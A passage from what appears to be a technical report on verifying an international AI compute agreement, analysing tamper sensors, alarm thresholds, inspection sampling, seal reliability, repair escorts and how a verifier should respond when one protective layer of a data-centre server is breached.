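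Cross-triggering can't help if no sensor responds. It can also add a shared point of failure, since a controller that relays messages for every layer could send false all-clear signals to all of them. The packages should therefore keep their own sensors and be able to respond without authorization from the enclosure.

### How many sensors should agree

Letting any one sensor trigger the response detects the most break-ins but also causes the most false alarms. Suppose each server enclosure has three independent sensors, each of which detects 90 percent of break-ins and raises 0.01 false alarms a year. The table uses the formula for threshold keys to calculate the results when one, two or all three sensors must trigger. The last column adds a power fault that disables all three sensors 10 percent of the time.

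| Sensors that must agree | Break-ins detected | False alarms a year, 1,000 servers | Break-ins detected with shared power fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 30 | 89.9% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.3 | 87.5% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.001 | 65.6% |

Without the power fault, requiring two sensors to agree lowers detection by less than three percentage points and removes 99 percent of the false alarms. With the fault, even the any-one rule gives slightly lower detection than a single sensor with reliable power. The common-cause formula implies that adding sensors on the same supply could never raise detection above 90 percent.

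The last column is also too optimistic if the operator controls the power. It applies to break-ins at random moments, but an operator can wait for the fault or cause it, and then none of the three rules detects anything. Treating loss of power as tampering would fix this, but the designer has to make the supply reliable first, because a fault that is present 10 percent of the time would put about 100 of the hall's 1,000 servers in alarm at any moment.

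Under the claim about open seizure, no more than 5 percent of accelerators may run without the verifier's consent. If a state seizes the hall and every server whose sensors miss the break-in runs freely, that would be about 1 server under the any-one rule, 28 under two-of-three and 271 under all-three. The limit is 50 servers, so the first two rules pass. With the shared power fault, all three rules fail, because even the any-one rule leaves about 101 servers running.

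The table's figure of 0.3 false alarms counts any two false alarms in the same server in the same year as a match. If they had to occur within a day of each other, the hall would have about one false match every 600 years. But a one-day limit would also miss an attacker who set off one sensor on Monday and another on Wednesday. The verifier could close this gap by investigating every alarm from a single sensor, even though it takes two sensors to erase a key.

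Shared disturbances matter more than these coincidences. A cooling failure could set off both the radio sensor and the temperature sensor. If that happened in one server in a thousand each year, it would add one false alarm a year to the hall, over three times the table's figure for two-of-three. Sensors that respond to different physical effects are less likely to give false alarms together or to miss the same attack.

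### When the response is a mistake

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. For the hall, 30 such interruptions a year would be tolerable, because hardware faults would already stop its 4,000 accelerators about 600 times a year at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 run. But a fleet of 100,000 servers would have 3,000 false alarms a year, or about eight a day.

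The damage from false alarms depends on how much hardware each alarm affects and whether anyone can undo the response. Suppose the hall's servers are NVL72 trays, 18 to a rack, and an alarm in any tray disables the whole rack of 72 accelerators. Thirty false alarms a year would cause 2,160 accelerator shutdowns. If the response were permanent, the operator would have to replace more than half the hall every year. If it only erased a startup key, and the verifier took two weeks to inspect the rack and restore the key, the hall would lose about 2 percent of its computing time.

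Requiring two sensors to agree reduces the permanent loss to about 22 accelerators a year, or 0.5 percent of those in the hall. Limiting each response to one tray reduces it further, to about one accelerator. A designer who wants an irreversible response should do both, and let a single sensor trigger only alerts or erasures that the verifier can reverse.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, argues that physically destroying a chip gives a stronger guarantee than erasing its keys. In its tests, some arrangements of explosives destroyed the chip, but several did not. Permits, safe handling and containment of the blast still have to be worked out. A false alarm could injure technicians working nearby as well as destroy the chip.

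Destruction can also remove the evidence of what happened. An operator might claim that a fault set off the response, and inspectors would have little left to examine. The readings that triggered the response should therefore be signed, so that the operator can't change them, and sent to a log outside the destroyed area. The log also helps if an outsider sets off the alarms deliberately. Cross-triggering makes this sabotage more attractive, because interfering with one sensor can disable equipment in several layers.

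### The break-in at Y-12

Alarms that go to people can fail even when the sensors work. On July 28, 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published the official account, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

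Several alarms went off, and the guards knew about them immediately. But a fixed camera that covered the area had been broken for about six months. One officer used a movable camera instead, contrary to policy, and missed the trespassers even though they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the trespassers hammered on the building's wall, officers assumed the noise came from maintenance workers. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

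Routine tests had missed some of the faults because testers checked only whether a device was sending a feed. One device had a feature that wasn't working, and nobody knew for how long. The DOE Office of Inspector General thought this feature would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone.

When equipment broke, Y-12 routinely sent officers to look instead. Two layers of protection therefore depended on the same guards, who had to stand in for broken cameras as well as respond to alarms. The site had also cut back its patrols. A senior official told the inquiry that heavy use of guards in place of equipment, together with false alarms, may have made them complacent. This is one person's judgment, and the public report gives no false alarm rate, but it fits the behavior of the officer who silenced the alarm.

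Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures. Officers often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. Although one contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards, the two layers were not independent, because the guards needed working cameras to judge the alarms.

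The same problem could change which alarm rule is best for the hall. Suppose there is one real break-in every ten years. About one alarm in 300 is then real under the any-one rule, compared with about one in four under two-of-three. If the people at the desk properly examine only 90 percent of the any-one alarms, that rule's detection rate falls to 89.9 percent, the same as with the shared power fault. Two-of-three would still detect 97.2 percent of break-ins if they properly examined all of its rarer alarms. A verifier can measure how reliably they examine alarms by staging unannounced break-ins and recording how often someone goes to look.

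## Inspections and repairs

Sensors can report an attack within seconds, but a skillfully replaced seal, a missing accelerator or a camera pointing the wrong way may go unnoticed until someone visits the hall. An inspection plan sets out who visits, how often, and how many servers they check. It also has to cover repairs, because a technician with permission to open a server can tamper with it more easily than an intruder can.

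A treaty could use inspections immediately. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe international inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet.

The main obstacle to on-site inspections is political. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn that governments may see inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. They also think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run, since nobody can tell what a chip has computed by looking at it.

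### What to check, how often and by whom

Automatic checks are cheap enough to cover every server. Checks that take an inspector's time or damage the hardware have to rely on samples. A plan for the hall might look like this:

| Check | How often | Coverage | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals, attestations, battery levels | Continuously | All servers | Verifier's staff abroad |
| Camera footage and door records | Daily | All exits and aisles | A separate group of the verifier's staff |
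| Seals and enclosure walls | Monthly, on a random date | 300 servers | Visiting inspectors |
| Inventory of server identities | Twice a year | All servers | A second team of inspectors |
| Accelerator packages | Monthly | 10 servers, opened | Hardware specialists |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked out many of the practical details for nuclear sites. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) distinguishes active seals from passive ones. An active seal has battery-powered electronics that monitor a loop, such as a fiber-optic cable, and log every opening, so the verifier can check it remotely every day. A passive seal has no electronics, so the verifier has to visit the site to examine it.

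The IAEA's 2001 glossary requires inspectors to examine the container and the wire or other attachment as well as the seal. An intact seal on a server's lid doesn't show that the back panel is intact, and the sides and underside of a server are hard to see in a full rack. The agency has a similar problem with heavy fuel containers, and can seal a container to something immovable so that nobody has to lift it to look underneath. A seal between the server and the rack could serve the same purpose.

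The 2001 glossary bases a camera's recording interval on how long the activity is in view. If two technicians can wheel a server out of the hall in five minutes, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes could miss them. Software can shorten the review by picking out images that show movement in a chosen area, but it would help less in a busy aisle than in a storeroom where nothing should move.

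The verifier may be able to share the data center's cameras. In *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel Management* (2018), the IAEA allows joint use of equipment if it can still be sure that the data are genuine and keeps its right to make independent observations.

### When an inner layer's delay counts

A chip package that takes ten hours to break into gives the verifier ten hours to react, provided the verifier already knows about the attack. The timing rule for nested layers is that an inner layer's delay counts only after an outer layer has detected the attack. The verifier can intervene in time if

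time of detection + response time < time when the attack is complete

Suppose the operator removes a server from the hall at hour 0 and gets it to a laboratory 24 hours later. Opening the enclosure takes one hour and each of the four packages takes ten, so the operator finishes at hour 65. The verifier needs 24 hours to investigate and revoke the server's keys, and then rejects anything signed with them. The table uses the worst case for each method of detection.

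| What alerts the verifier | Hour of detection | Keys revoked | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera alert at the exit | 0 | 24 | 41 hours |
| Server stops sending signals, investigated after 12 hours | 12 | 36 | 29 hours |
| Daily review of footage | 24 | 48 | 17 hours |
| Weekly review of footage | 168 | 192 | 127 hours too late |
| Monthly inspection | 720 | 744 | 679 hours too late |

With weekly reviews, doubling the strength of the packages would not help, because each would have to hold out for almost 42 hours for the verifier to intervene in time. Reviewing the footage daily is likely to be much cheaper than making the packages that strong. An attacker who needs only the first package would finish at hour 35, and in that case only the live alert would come early enough.

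An enclosure alarm in the laboratory may never reach the verifier, because the operator controls the communications there. Automatic erasure still works because it requires no one to respond. When a state openly seizes the hall, the verifier knows at once, so the full delay is available for a response, but it is useful only if the verifier can act in that time.

An operator can still alter more accelerators before detection when inspections are less frequent. At the hypothetical rate of 16 a day used earlier, a laboratory could alter 480 accelerators between monthly inspections and 112 between weekly ones.

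Nuclear inspectors decide how soon they must detect missing material by how quickly it could be used. *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, an Argonne National Laboratory report, explains that this time should be of the same order as the conversion time, the minimum needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA usually aims for a detection probability of at least 90 percent, and most often 95 percent.

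For the hall, the equivalent of conversion time is how long the altered accelerators would need to complete a forbidden training run. A run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about a month on the whole hall but several years on 11 servers. Large violations therefore need faster checks than small ones, but they are also much easier to find.

### How many servers to inspect

If inspectors choose servers at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is approximately

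P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^m

The fraction of servers that inspectors check is f, the chance that a check on an altered server finds the alteration is d, and the number of altered servers is m. Suppose the operator has altered ten of the 1,000 servers (m = 10), the inspectors check 300 (f = 0.3), and d is 0.9. Each altered server has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent chance of discovery. The chance that all ten escape is 0.73^10, or about 4 percent, so the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of detecting the tampering.

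The 96 percent chance of detection assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently. But if the operator can open and restore this type of seal without leaving a trace, every check will fail. If there is a 20 percent chance that the operator can do this, the chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 96 percent, or about 77 percent.

| Servers inspected | Detection if the seals are sound | Detection with a 20% chance that they aren't |
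|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 49% |
| 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 300 | 96% | 77% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The last column can't exceed 80 percent, however large the sample. The hall's claim about secret alteration requires 90 percent, so a verifier with this doubt about its seals can't support the claim by sending more inspectors and needs another kind of evidence.

With sound seals, the necessary sample depends mostly on the size of the violation:

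| Servers altered | Time to match DeepSeek's V3 run | Inspections needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 |
| 100 | 9 months | 25 |
| 11 | 7 years | About 210 |

An inspector living near the hall could check 25 servers every week, which would quickly expose a large violation, and a visiting team could check a few hundred each month to look for small ones. Sampling is a poor defense against theft of model weights because one altered server may be enough to steal them. An inspection of 300 servers would find that server only 27 percent of the time.

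The calculation also fails if the operator can predict the sample, because the operator can then alter the other 700 servers. Inspectors should draw the sample after they arrive. At ten minutes per server, 300 checks take 50 hours, or about three days for two pairs of inspectors. During that time, the operator could replace an altered server awaiting inspection with one that has already passed. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to make sure they verify each item only once, and to "freeze" material until they can measure it. Data center inspectors could put a temporary seal on every rack on the first morning.

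### How reliable seals are

Published tests suggest that 20 percent may be too low an estimate of the chance that a capable operator can defeat a seal. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed 198 seals that their team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had not previously examined. They demonstrated 289 attacks and defeated every seal quickly, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Another Los Alamos study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, reached the same result for 79 passive seals, several of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control.

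Price did not indicate a seal's quality in either study. Johnston and colleagues add that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. They found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often improve it greatly, but that users almost never made those changes.

These results are old, and newer seals may be better. The tests also show that specialists could defeat each seal, not how likely it is that a particular operator could do so hundreds of times in front of trained inspectors. But a state operator can hire specialists too. The IAEA now requires a vulnerability assessment, by its own staff or outside experts, before it authorizes equipment for use. A treaty verifier should do the same for the exact seal it plans to use, and spend at least as much on training inspectors as on the seals.

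The verifier can measure d by secretly placing tampered seals among the genuine ones. If inspectors find 45 of 50, d is probably between 78 and 97 percent. But this test can't measure the 20 percent, because the verifier can only plant seals tampered with by methods it knows.

### Two measures on every path

To avoid relying on any single device, the IAEA uses dual containment and surveillance (dual C/S). Containment means walls, containers and seals that prevent undetected access, and surveillance means observation by cameras, other instruments or inspectors. In a dual system, at least two devices cover each plausible path for diverting material. The IAEA requires these devices to be "functionally independent and not subject to a common tampering or failure mode," which designers normally achieve by using different physical principles. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the examples of two different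 types of seal and a seal combined with surveillance.

Duplicating a device does not meet this definition. The agency calls that arrangement "single C/S with backup." The backup protects against equipment failure, but someone who knows how to defeat the first device can defeat the backup in the same way.

The sampling example shows how much this requirement matters. Suppose the verifier adds a second measure to each server, also with a 90 percent chance of revealing an alteration and a 20 percent chance that the operator can defeat it without trace. Inspectors check both measures on the same 300 servers. If one method defeats both measures, detection rises only from 77 to 78 percent. If the weaknesses are independent, detection rises to 93 percent, which meets the hall's 90 percent requirement, and the upper limit rises from 80 to 96 percent.

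Covering "each plausible path" with two measures is just as demanding. A seal and a camera both cover the removal of a server through the door. For tampering inside the hall, the camera counts as one of the two measures only if it shows who is working on which server. If only one measure covers the coolant connection, the system isn't dual, however good the two measures on the lid are.

Dual C/S costs more to install, but it can reduce the work of re-verification. In a nuclear store, re-verification means measuring material again because inspectors can no longer be sure that nobody has touched it. The IAEA says a dual system can require less periodic remeasurement than a single one, and recommends it for material that is difficult to reach or measure. In a data hall, re-verification means opening an enclosure and examining the accelerators inside, which stops the server and carries its own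 risks.

Dual C/S can also make it easier to recover from accidents. Suppose a data center has 1,000 servers, and each year accidents damage the seals on 2 percent of them and independently interrupt the camera records for 2 percent. With seals alone, inspectors would have to open and re-verify 20 servers a year. With both seals and cameras, they would lose all their evidence about a server only once every two or three years. Inspectors would still have to address a single failure, because under the IAEA's rules a dual system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked, both confirm the operator's declarations and neither shows signs of tampering. But if only the seal failed, they may be able to replace it without opening the server.

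These savings depend on keeping both systems working. Argonne National Laboratory notes that seals and cameras need installation, maintenance, repair and data review, and says agencies should always check whether the equipment is worth the cost.

### When a seal hides other evidence

Two tamper-evident layers provide two sources of evidence only if the inspector can see both. Entrust's nShield Edge, a small device for storing cryptographic keys, has an inner module covered in epoxy and an outer case with a security seal. Entrust notes that the epoxy would also be tamper-evident if anyone could inspect it. But inspecting it would mean breaking the outer seal, so the epoxy only makes tampering harder. If an attacker can replace the seal without trace, the only evidence left may be marks on the epoxy that inspectors won't see.

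On Entrust's Solo XC card, by contrast, the metal lid over the epoxy is only cosmetic and comes off for inspection. A server designer could allow similar access with, for example, an inner window or a cover that the verifier can remove and reseal. The packages can also send electronic status reports through the closed enclosure, although the verifier then relies on the packages' keys.

Otherwise, inspectors have to open some servers, breaking their outer seals. If ten servers each contain one altered package and each check again works 90 percent of the time, opening ten random servers a month gives only a 9 percent chance of finding an altered package that month. Over a year, with 120 different servers opened, the chance is 68 percent. That is too slow for the 30-day claim, but it could still worry an operator that wants to hide its tampering for years.

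### Schedules that link the layers

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the strengths of some cover the weaknesses of others. An inspection schedule can undo this by giving several layers the same weakness, for example when they share inspectors or a seal supplier. The difference between 78 and 93 percent shows the effect of sharing a supplier.

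Suppose inspectors have an independent 10 percent chance of missing the tampering in each of three layers. There is also a 2 percent chance that the operator has bribed or misled a team, which then misses everything it is supposed to check.

| Who inspects | Chance of missing the tampering in all three layers |
|---|---|
| One team for all three layers | 2.1% |
| Two teams, one of which covers two layers | 0.35% |
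| A team for each layer | 0.16% |

The second team brings most of the benefit, as long as the same bribe or false briefing doesn't reach both teams. The two teams should have different managers and report separately to the verifier.

Checking all three layers on one monthly visit is convenient, but it leaves a month between visits. Inspectors could instead check one layer every ten days, which requires the same number of checks and shortens the gap between visits to ten days. They would still check each layer only once a month.

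Fixed inspection dates also make it easier to hide violations that leave no marks. An operator could run a forbidden cable between two clusters for five days after each inspection and then remove it, and inspectors would never see it. If each day instead has a 1 in 30 chance of a visit, the chance of a visit during any five-day period is 16 percent. An operator that connects the cable for five days every month for a year has an 87 percent chance of being caught, assuming the inspectors recognize the cable.

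Inspectors visit the Embalse nuclear power plant in Argentina for an announced week every 45 days and make unannounced visits in between, according to an Argonne National Laboratory report. The IAEA cautions that short-notice inspections are difficult if the journey from the border takes longer than the notice period. A data center in a remote area might therefore need resident inspectors.

Maintenance can also take all the layers out of service at once. Suppose each of the three layers is out of service for eight hours a month. If the outages came at independent random times, all three layers would be out together for less than a minute a year on average. If the operator does all the maintenance in one monthly window, all three are out together for 96 hours a year. Operators have good reason to prefer one window, because a large training run then stops only once a month. The verifier should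 at least insist that the cameras keep working while the enclosures are open.

### Repairs

A repair is a routine, authorized opening of the outer layer. At the fault rate used earlier, the hall would need up to 600 repairs a year, or about 50 a month. The operator can break the treaty's limit by altering 11 servers, which it could do by misusing fewer than 2 percent of a year's repairs.

Spare capacity reduces the pressure to open servers quickly. If the hall has 50 extra servers, failed ones can stay sealed for a month while the spares take over. With weekly repairs, about 12 spares would be enough. Either figure needs a margin for months with unusually many failures. Monthly repairs are easier to supervise, but they concentrate the risk in one session and tie up 5 percent more hardware.

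Designers can also put parts that wear out beyond the sensitive boundary, like the fans of the nShield Connect. For repairs inside the enclosure, the verifier should send an escort and follow a fixed order:

1. Before anyone opens the server, the escort inspects the seal and enclosure as carefully as in a normal inspection. Otherwise, an operator could request a repair to get rid of the evidence of earlier tampering.
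2. The escort watches the work under a camera that the verifier controls, and examines the packages while they are visible.
3. Replacement parts come from a sealed store that the verifier has already checked. The escort matches the identity of each removed part to the list and locks it away, so that the operator can't study it or use it elsewhere.
4. The escort closes the enclosure, records new reference readings for its sensors and applies a seal with a new number. A colleague abroad confirms that the signals have returned before the server goes back to work.

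Escorting 50 repairs a month, at two hours each, would take 100 hours. That is twice the inspection time for 300 servers, so a verifier that staffs only for inspections will have far too few people.

Repairs also let inspectors regularly check evidence that the outer seal hides. Inspectors still need to open servers at random, because the operator decides which faults to report and may not report any in an altered server.

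Some servers have to be opened before an escort can arrive, such as when coolant is leaking onto a live circuit. The IAEA expects notice "by the fastest means available" when someone breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency. The treaty should allow emergency openings with the same notice, but count the server as altered until inspectors have examined it. An operator that reported 11 emergencies in a month would then exceed its limit until the inspectors arrived.

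The inspection sample should give extra weight to recently repaired servers, because alterations are easier to hide among repairs. For example, a verifier with 300 monthly checks could use 50 on all the servers repaired since the last visit and pick the other 250 at random from the rest. If the operator hid ten alterations among the repairs, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. If it altered ten other servers instead, the chance of detection with sound seals would fall only from 96 to 93 percent.

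## What a breach of one layer says about the others

An inspector who finds a torn seal has to decide how far to trust the layers that look undamaged. If a passing trolley tore the seal, the chip packages inside the server are as trustworthy as before, but they may be compromised too if a skilled operator opened the server. The verifier usually has to act before it knows which happened.

### Three explanations for a failure

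| Explanation | What it discredits | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Local fault | The failed layer on one server, for as long as it was out of action | Everything else, unless the fault also reached another layer |
| Flaw in a type of device | That layer on every server with the same device, in every hall, and any other layer that uses the same part | Layers built from different parts |
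| Deliberate attack | Every layer the attacker could have reached, on every server they could have reached | Layers off the attacker's route, with less confidence than before |

A fault that looks local may also exist elsewhere, because two barriers can share a dependency that no one has noticed. Sakharov's examples include a software process, a mechanical support and a maintenance procedure. A loose connector on one server may look like a local fault, but if the repair manual leaves out the step that tightens it, every server that technicians have repaired has the same fault.

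A flaw in a type of device is a reason to distrust the layer that depends on it, even where nobody has attacked that layer. When researchers showed that they could copy attestation keys from server processors, verifiers everywhere had reason to doubt those keys. A breach can also reflect both a flaw and a deliberate attack by the operator, since an operator that discovers such a flaw has a strong reason to use it.

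### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' rule shows how much a deliberate attack on one layer should reduce confidence in the next. In the earlier model, skilled attackers make up 20 percent of the total and defeat a layer with probability 0.46, while ordinary ones succeed with probability 0.01. Out of 1,000 attacks on one layer, skilled attackers make 200 and succeed in 92. Ordinary attackers make 800 and succeed in 8. If the verifier learns that an attacker has defeated the layer, the chance that the attacker is skilled is therefore 92 in 100:

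P(skilled | layer defeated) = (0.2 × 0.46) / (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.92

The chance that a given second layer also fails against this attacker is

0.92 × 0.46 + 0.08 × 0.01 ≈ 0.42

After one layer is breached, the chance that any given other layer fails is more than four times the 10 percent that applied before the breach. The chance that two other layers both fail rises from about 4 percent to 19 percent.

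The result depends on how likely the verifier thought a skilled attacker was to begin with:

| Skilled, before the breach | Second layer fails, before | Skilled, after the breach | Second layer fails, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 32% | 15% |
| 5% | 3% | 71% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 92% | 42% |
| 50% | 24% | 98% | 45% |

After one layer is breached, a verifier that had almost ruled out a skilled attacker should consider a breach of the second layer about ten times more likely than before. The increase should be smaller for a verifier that already thought a skilled attacker was as likely as not.

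The calculation assumes that an attacker defeated the first layer. If there is an even chance that the damage was an accident, the figure for the second layer falls to 26 percent, halfway between 10 and 42. The calculation also assumes that the same attacker then attacks the second layer, that skill helps equally against both, and that the layers share no other weakness. If both contain the same faulty part, 42 percent is far too low.

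A layer that raises an alarm has not been defeated, and the alarm makes it more likely that the attacker is ordinary rather than skilled. In the model, an alarm lowers the chance that the attacker is skilled from 20 to 12 percent, and the chance that the second layer would fail from 10 to 6.4 percent. The verifier should therefore worry more about a server that someone has opened without setting off an alarm than about one whose alarm went off.

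### An open server with an intact package

Suppose inspectors find a server that was opened without raising an alarm, and the four packages inside look untouched. The enclosure has failed. The packages may have withstood an attack, or the attacker may have wanted only the wiring between the chips and never touched the packages. The attacker may also have altered a package and repaired the marks, or replaced it with one that looks the same.

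How reassuring it is to find nothing wrong with the packages depends on how they were checked. If the attacker went on to attack the packages, the model gives a 42 percent chance that a given package has failed. A clean result from a laboratory examination that detects 90 percent of alterations reduces this to 7 percent. A clean result from a quick look that detects half of them reduces it only to 27 percent. If the inspector looks only for marks that this attacker knows how to remove, finding none leaves the chance at 42 percent.

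### An altered package with no server alarm

If a chip package has been altered but the verifier received no alarm from the server enclosure around it, whoever altered the package may have got through the enclosure without setting off the alarm. They may also have avoided the enclosure by altering the package at the factory, before an assembler closed the server, or during an authorized repair. Another possibility is that the alarm went off but didn't reach the verifier because the connection between them failed.

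How the tampering happened determines what else is suspect. If someone opened the enclosure without being detected, every enclosure of that design is suspect. If someone altered the chip package at the factory, the whole production run is suspect, including packages in other countries, but this gives no reason to doubt the enclosure. If the alteration happened during a repair, the escorts and the store of spare parts are suspect.

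Quick checks can rule out some explanations. If someone altered the whole production run, the next package from it should show the same alteration, so a few unaltered packages rule this out, provided the examination can recognize the change. If nobody has ever repaired the server, a repair can't be the explanation. But a repair record alone is weak evidence, because with up to 600 repairs a year among 1,000 servers, as many as 45 percent of servers would have at least one repair during a year anyway.

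### A camera gap with no other evidence

A gap in the footage removes one source of evidence about whatever the camera covered, but it does not show that anyone crossed a boundary.

Nuclear inspectors dealt with such a gap in 2023 at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant for reprocessing spent fuel. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, reports that on January 28, maintenance on a power panel put out every light in the cell that feeds spent fuel to a cutting machine, so the IAEA's camera could see nothing. A Japanese report on the cause, *再処理工場査察機器設置場所における全消灯の事象の発生に係る原因調査および再発防止対策について*, says the darkness lasted about two hours. The inspectors had expected only some of the lights to go out. One of them raised the matter on February 9, after reviewing the images.

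The cause was mundane, but discovery took 12 days. In the earlier example, an operator needed only 65 hours to take a server to a laboratory and open all four packages. An operator could also wheel 24 servers out of a hall during two hours of darkness, at a rate of one every five minutes. Cameras should therefore trigger an alert for a dark picture as well as a lost signal.

A gap should raise suspicion modestly, and other evidence can reverse the increase. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the operator is tampering in any given month. Accidents cause a gap in 10 percent of months, and an operator that is tampering would cause a gap half the time. After a gap, the chance of tampering is about 5 percent. If inspectors then check every seal in the affected area with a method that finds 90 percent of alterations, and find nothing, the chance drops to 0.5 percent. If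 there is also a 20 percent chance that the operator can defeat this type of seal without a trace, the chance of tampering drops only to 1.4 percent, which is above the 1 percent estimated before the gap.

### The order of response

The verifier should preserve evidence before doing anything else, because most later steps destroy some of it. Entrust's *Security Incident and Response* recommends taking a witnessed snapshot of the unit and deciding deliberately whether to switch it off. Switching it off may erase evidence, but leaving it on may let malicious software keep running. Under a treaty, both sides should witness the snapshot.

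Whether to shut down a device after a breach depends on the device, so the verifier should decide in advance. One key-storage device described in Thales' *Tamper Events* can't report the cause of a tamper event until someone reboots it. Entrust's nShield Connect periodically sends a message that the recipient can use to check the device's audit log for missing or altered entries. The *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Security Manual* advises waiting at least 17 minutes after the last log entry before a planned shutdown, so that this message is sent. After a sudden power failure, nobody can trust the entries logged since the last such message.

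Evidence stored inside a failed layer is suspect too. According to the same manual, customers cannot rely on the Connect's tamper log if they have reason to believe someone has tampered with the device. The verifier's most reliable records are therefore those sent off the server before the breach.

The verifier then quarantines the server by no longer accepting its signatures, disconnecting it from the network and sealing it in place under a working camera. The operator shouldn't remove the server to run its own tests. A spare server can take over the work.

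The size of the possible violation should determine how much else stops. eCFR's *Alarm resolution*, a federal regulation, covers American facilities with weapons-usable nuclear material. If an estimated sudden loss exceeds five kilograms by the regulator's weighted measure, the facility must suspend the related processing until it finishes investigating, unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. Continuous processes may run for another 24 hours while staff look for errors in the records. A treaty could similarly require inspectors to quarantine one server for one broken seal, and to stop a training run only if the evidence suggested that more than ten servers were affected.

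The third step is a check that does not depend on the failed layer. If the seal failed, another seal of the same type is little help, but the enclosure's key, the camera footage and the identities of the packages may help. Some checks need no hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as largely independent of the technical methods, but says their effectiveness is unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

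The verifier then revokes and replaces keys, and the number depends on the explanation. Entrust's instructions for its own products also match the response to the cause. If a thief takes enough operator cards to unlock certain keys, the customer revokes those keys. If an attacker has subverted a module's memory, the customer destroys the module and revokes all the keys in the group of modules that share its master key. In the hall, an accident to one enclosure requires one new key, while a flaw in a type of processor requires 1,000. Issuing those 1,000 keys is pointless until the flaw is fixed or another layer blocks the attack, because they would leak in the same way. Reports that the server signed since its last successful independent check, possibly a month's worth, are also in doubt.

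The fifth step is to widen the sample. If inspectors check 300 of the 1,000 servers and find one altered, the operator may still have altered more than its limit of ten. If it had altered 11, even inspectors who never missed an alteration would find no more than one of them about 11 percent of the time. Checking the whole hall at ten minutes a server would take two pairs of inspectors about ten days. If they can't do that, they should start with servers that share something with the altered one, such as its production batch, repair technician or aisle, and add some at random in case they guessed the wrong connection.

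Only then should the verifier decide whether to return the server to service.

### When nobody can find the cause

Entrust tells customers to examine the Solo XC, the card with temperature, voltage and battery sensors, and its surroundings after a tamper event. If the customer finds the source and considers it harmless, the card can restart. If nobody can find the source, Entrust says the customer should treat the card as compromised and either destroy it or return it for secure destruction. The current manual applies the same rule to a newer card, the nShield 5s.

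The rule for the nShield Connect's outer case is milder. If the lid is closed and there are no signs of tampering, Entrust lets the customer reset the appliance and restore its keys, even if the alarm is unexplained. This may be reasonable for a company that controls access to its own server room, since the card inside has its own protection. It is a poor rule for a treaty, because an operator able to repair the signs of tampering would pass the examination and get its appliance back.

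The Solo XC rule suits a treaty better because an unexplained alarm counts against the hardware, but it still needs two changes. First, the verifier must find the cause of the alarm, or at least confirm it, because the operator wants to find a harmless one. Second, the server should have to pass an independent check even when the cause seems obvious, because a harmless cause doesn't rule out tampering. An operator could arrange a cooling failure, let the temperature sensor respond, and open the server during the confusion.

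The rule would also make the operator lose hardware. If any one sensor can raise an alarm, the hall has about 30 false alarms a year. If inspectors could not explain a third of them, the operator would lose ten servers a year, or 1 percent of the hall. Those servers contain 40 accelerators, which is as many altered accelerators as the treaty allows. The verifier should let the operator destroy the servers under supervision and install verified replacements, so that false alarms don't use up the allowance.

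### Fault or cheating

Deciding that a server is untrustworthy does not require blaming anyone. Deciding that the operator cheated does, and both kinds of mistake are expensive.

If the verifier excuses every anomaly, detection no longer deters cheating. Suppose, as before, that deterring the operator requires a chance of punishment above 20 percent. If the verifier detects 90 percent of violations but accepts an innocent explanation for four out of five of those it detects, the chance of punishment is 18 percent, which is too low to deter the operator.

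Treating every anomaly as cheating would soon end the agreement. Even if an alarm requires two sensors to agree, the hall has about 0.3 false alarms a year. If the first false alarm ended the agreement, it would have a 26 percent chance of ending within a year and a 95 percent chance within ten, even with an honest operator.

Baker and colleagues propose intermediate steps. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can then focus its checks on the suspicious site, ask for more intrusive access, or in an extreme case demand that some computing clusters shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues point out that the burden of a focused investigation gives the operator a reason to avoid careless mistakes.

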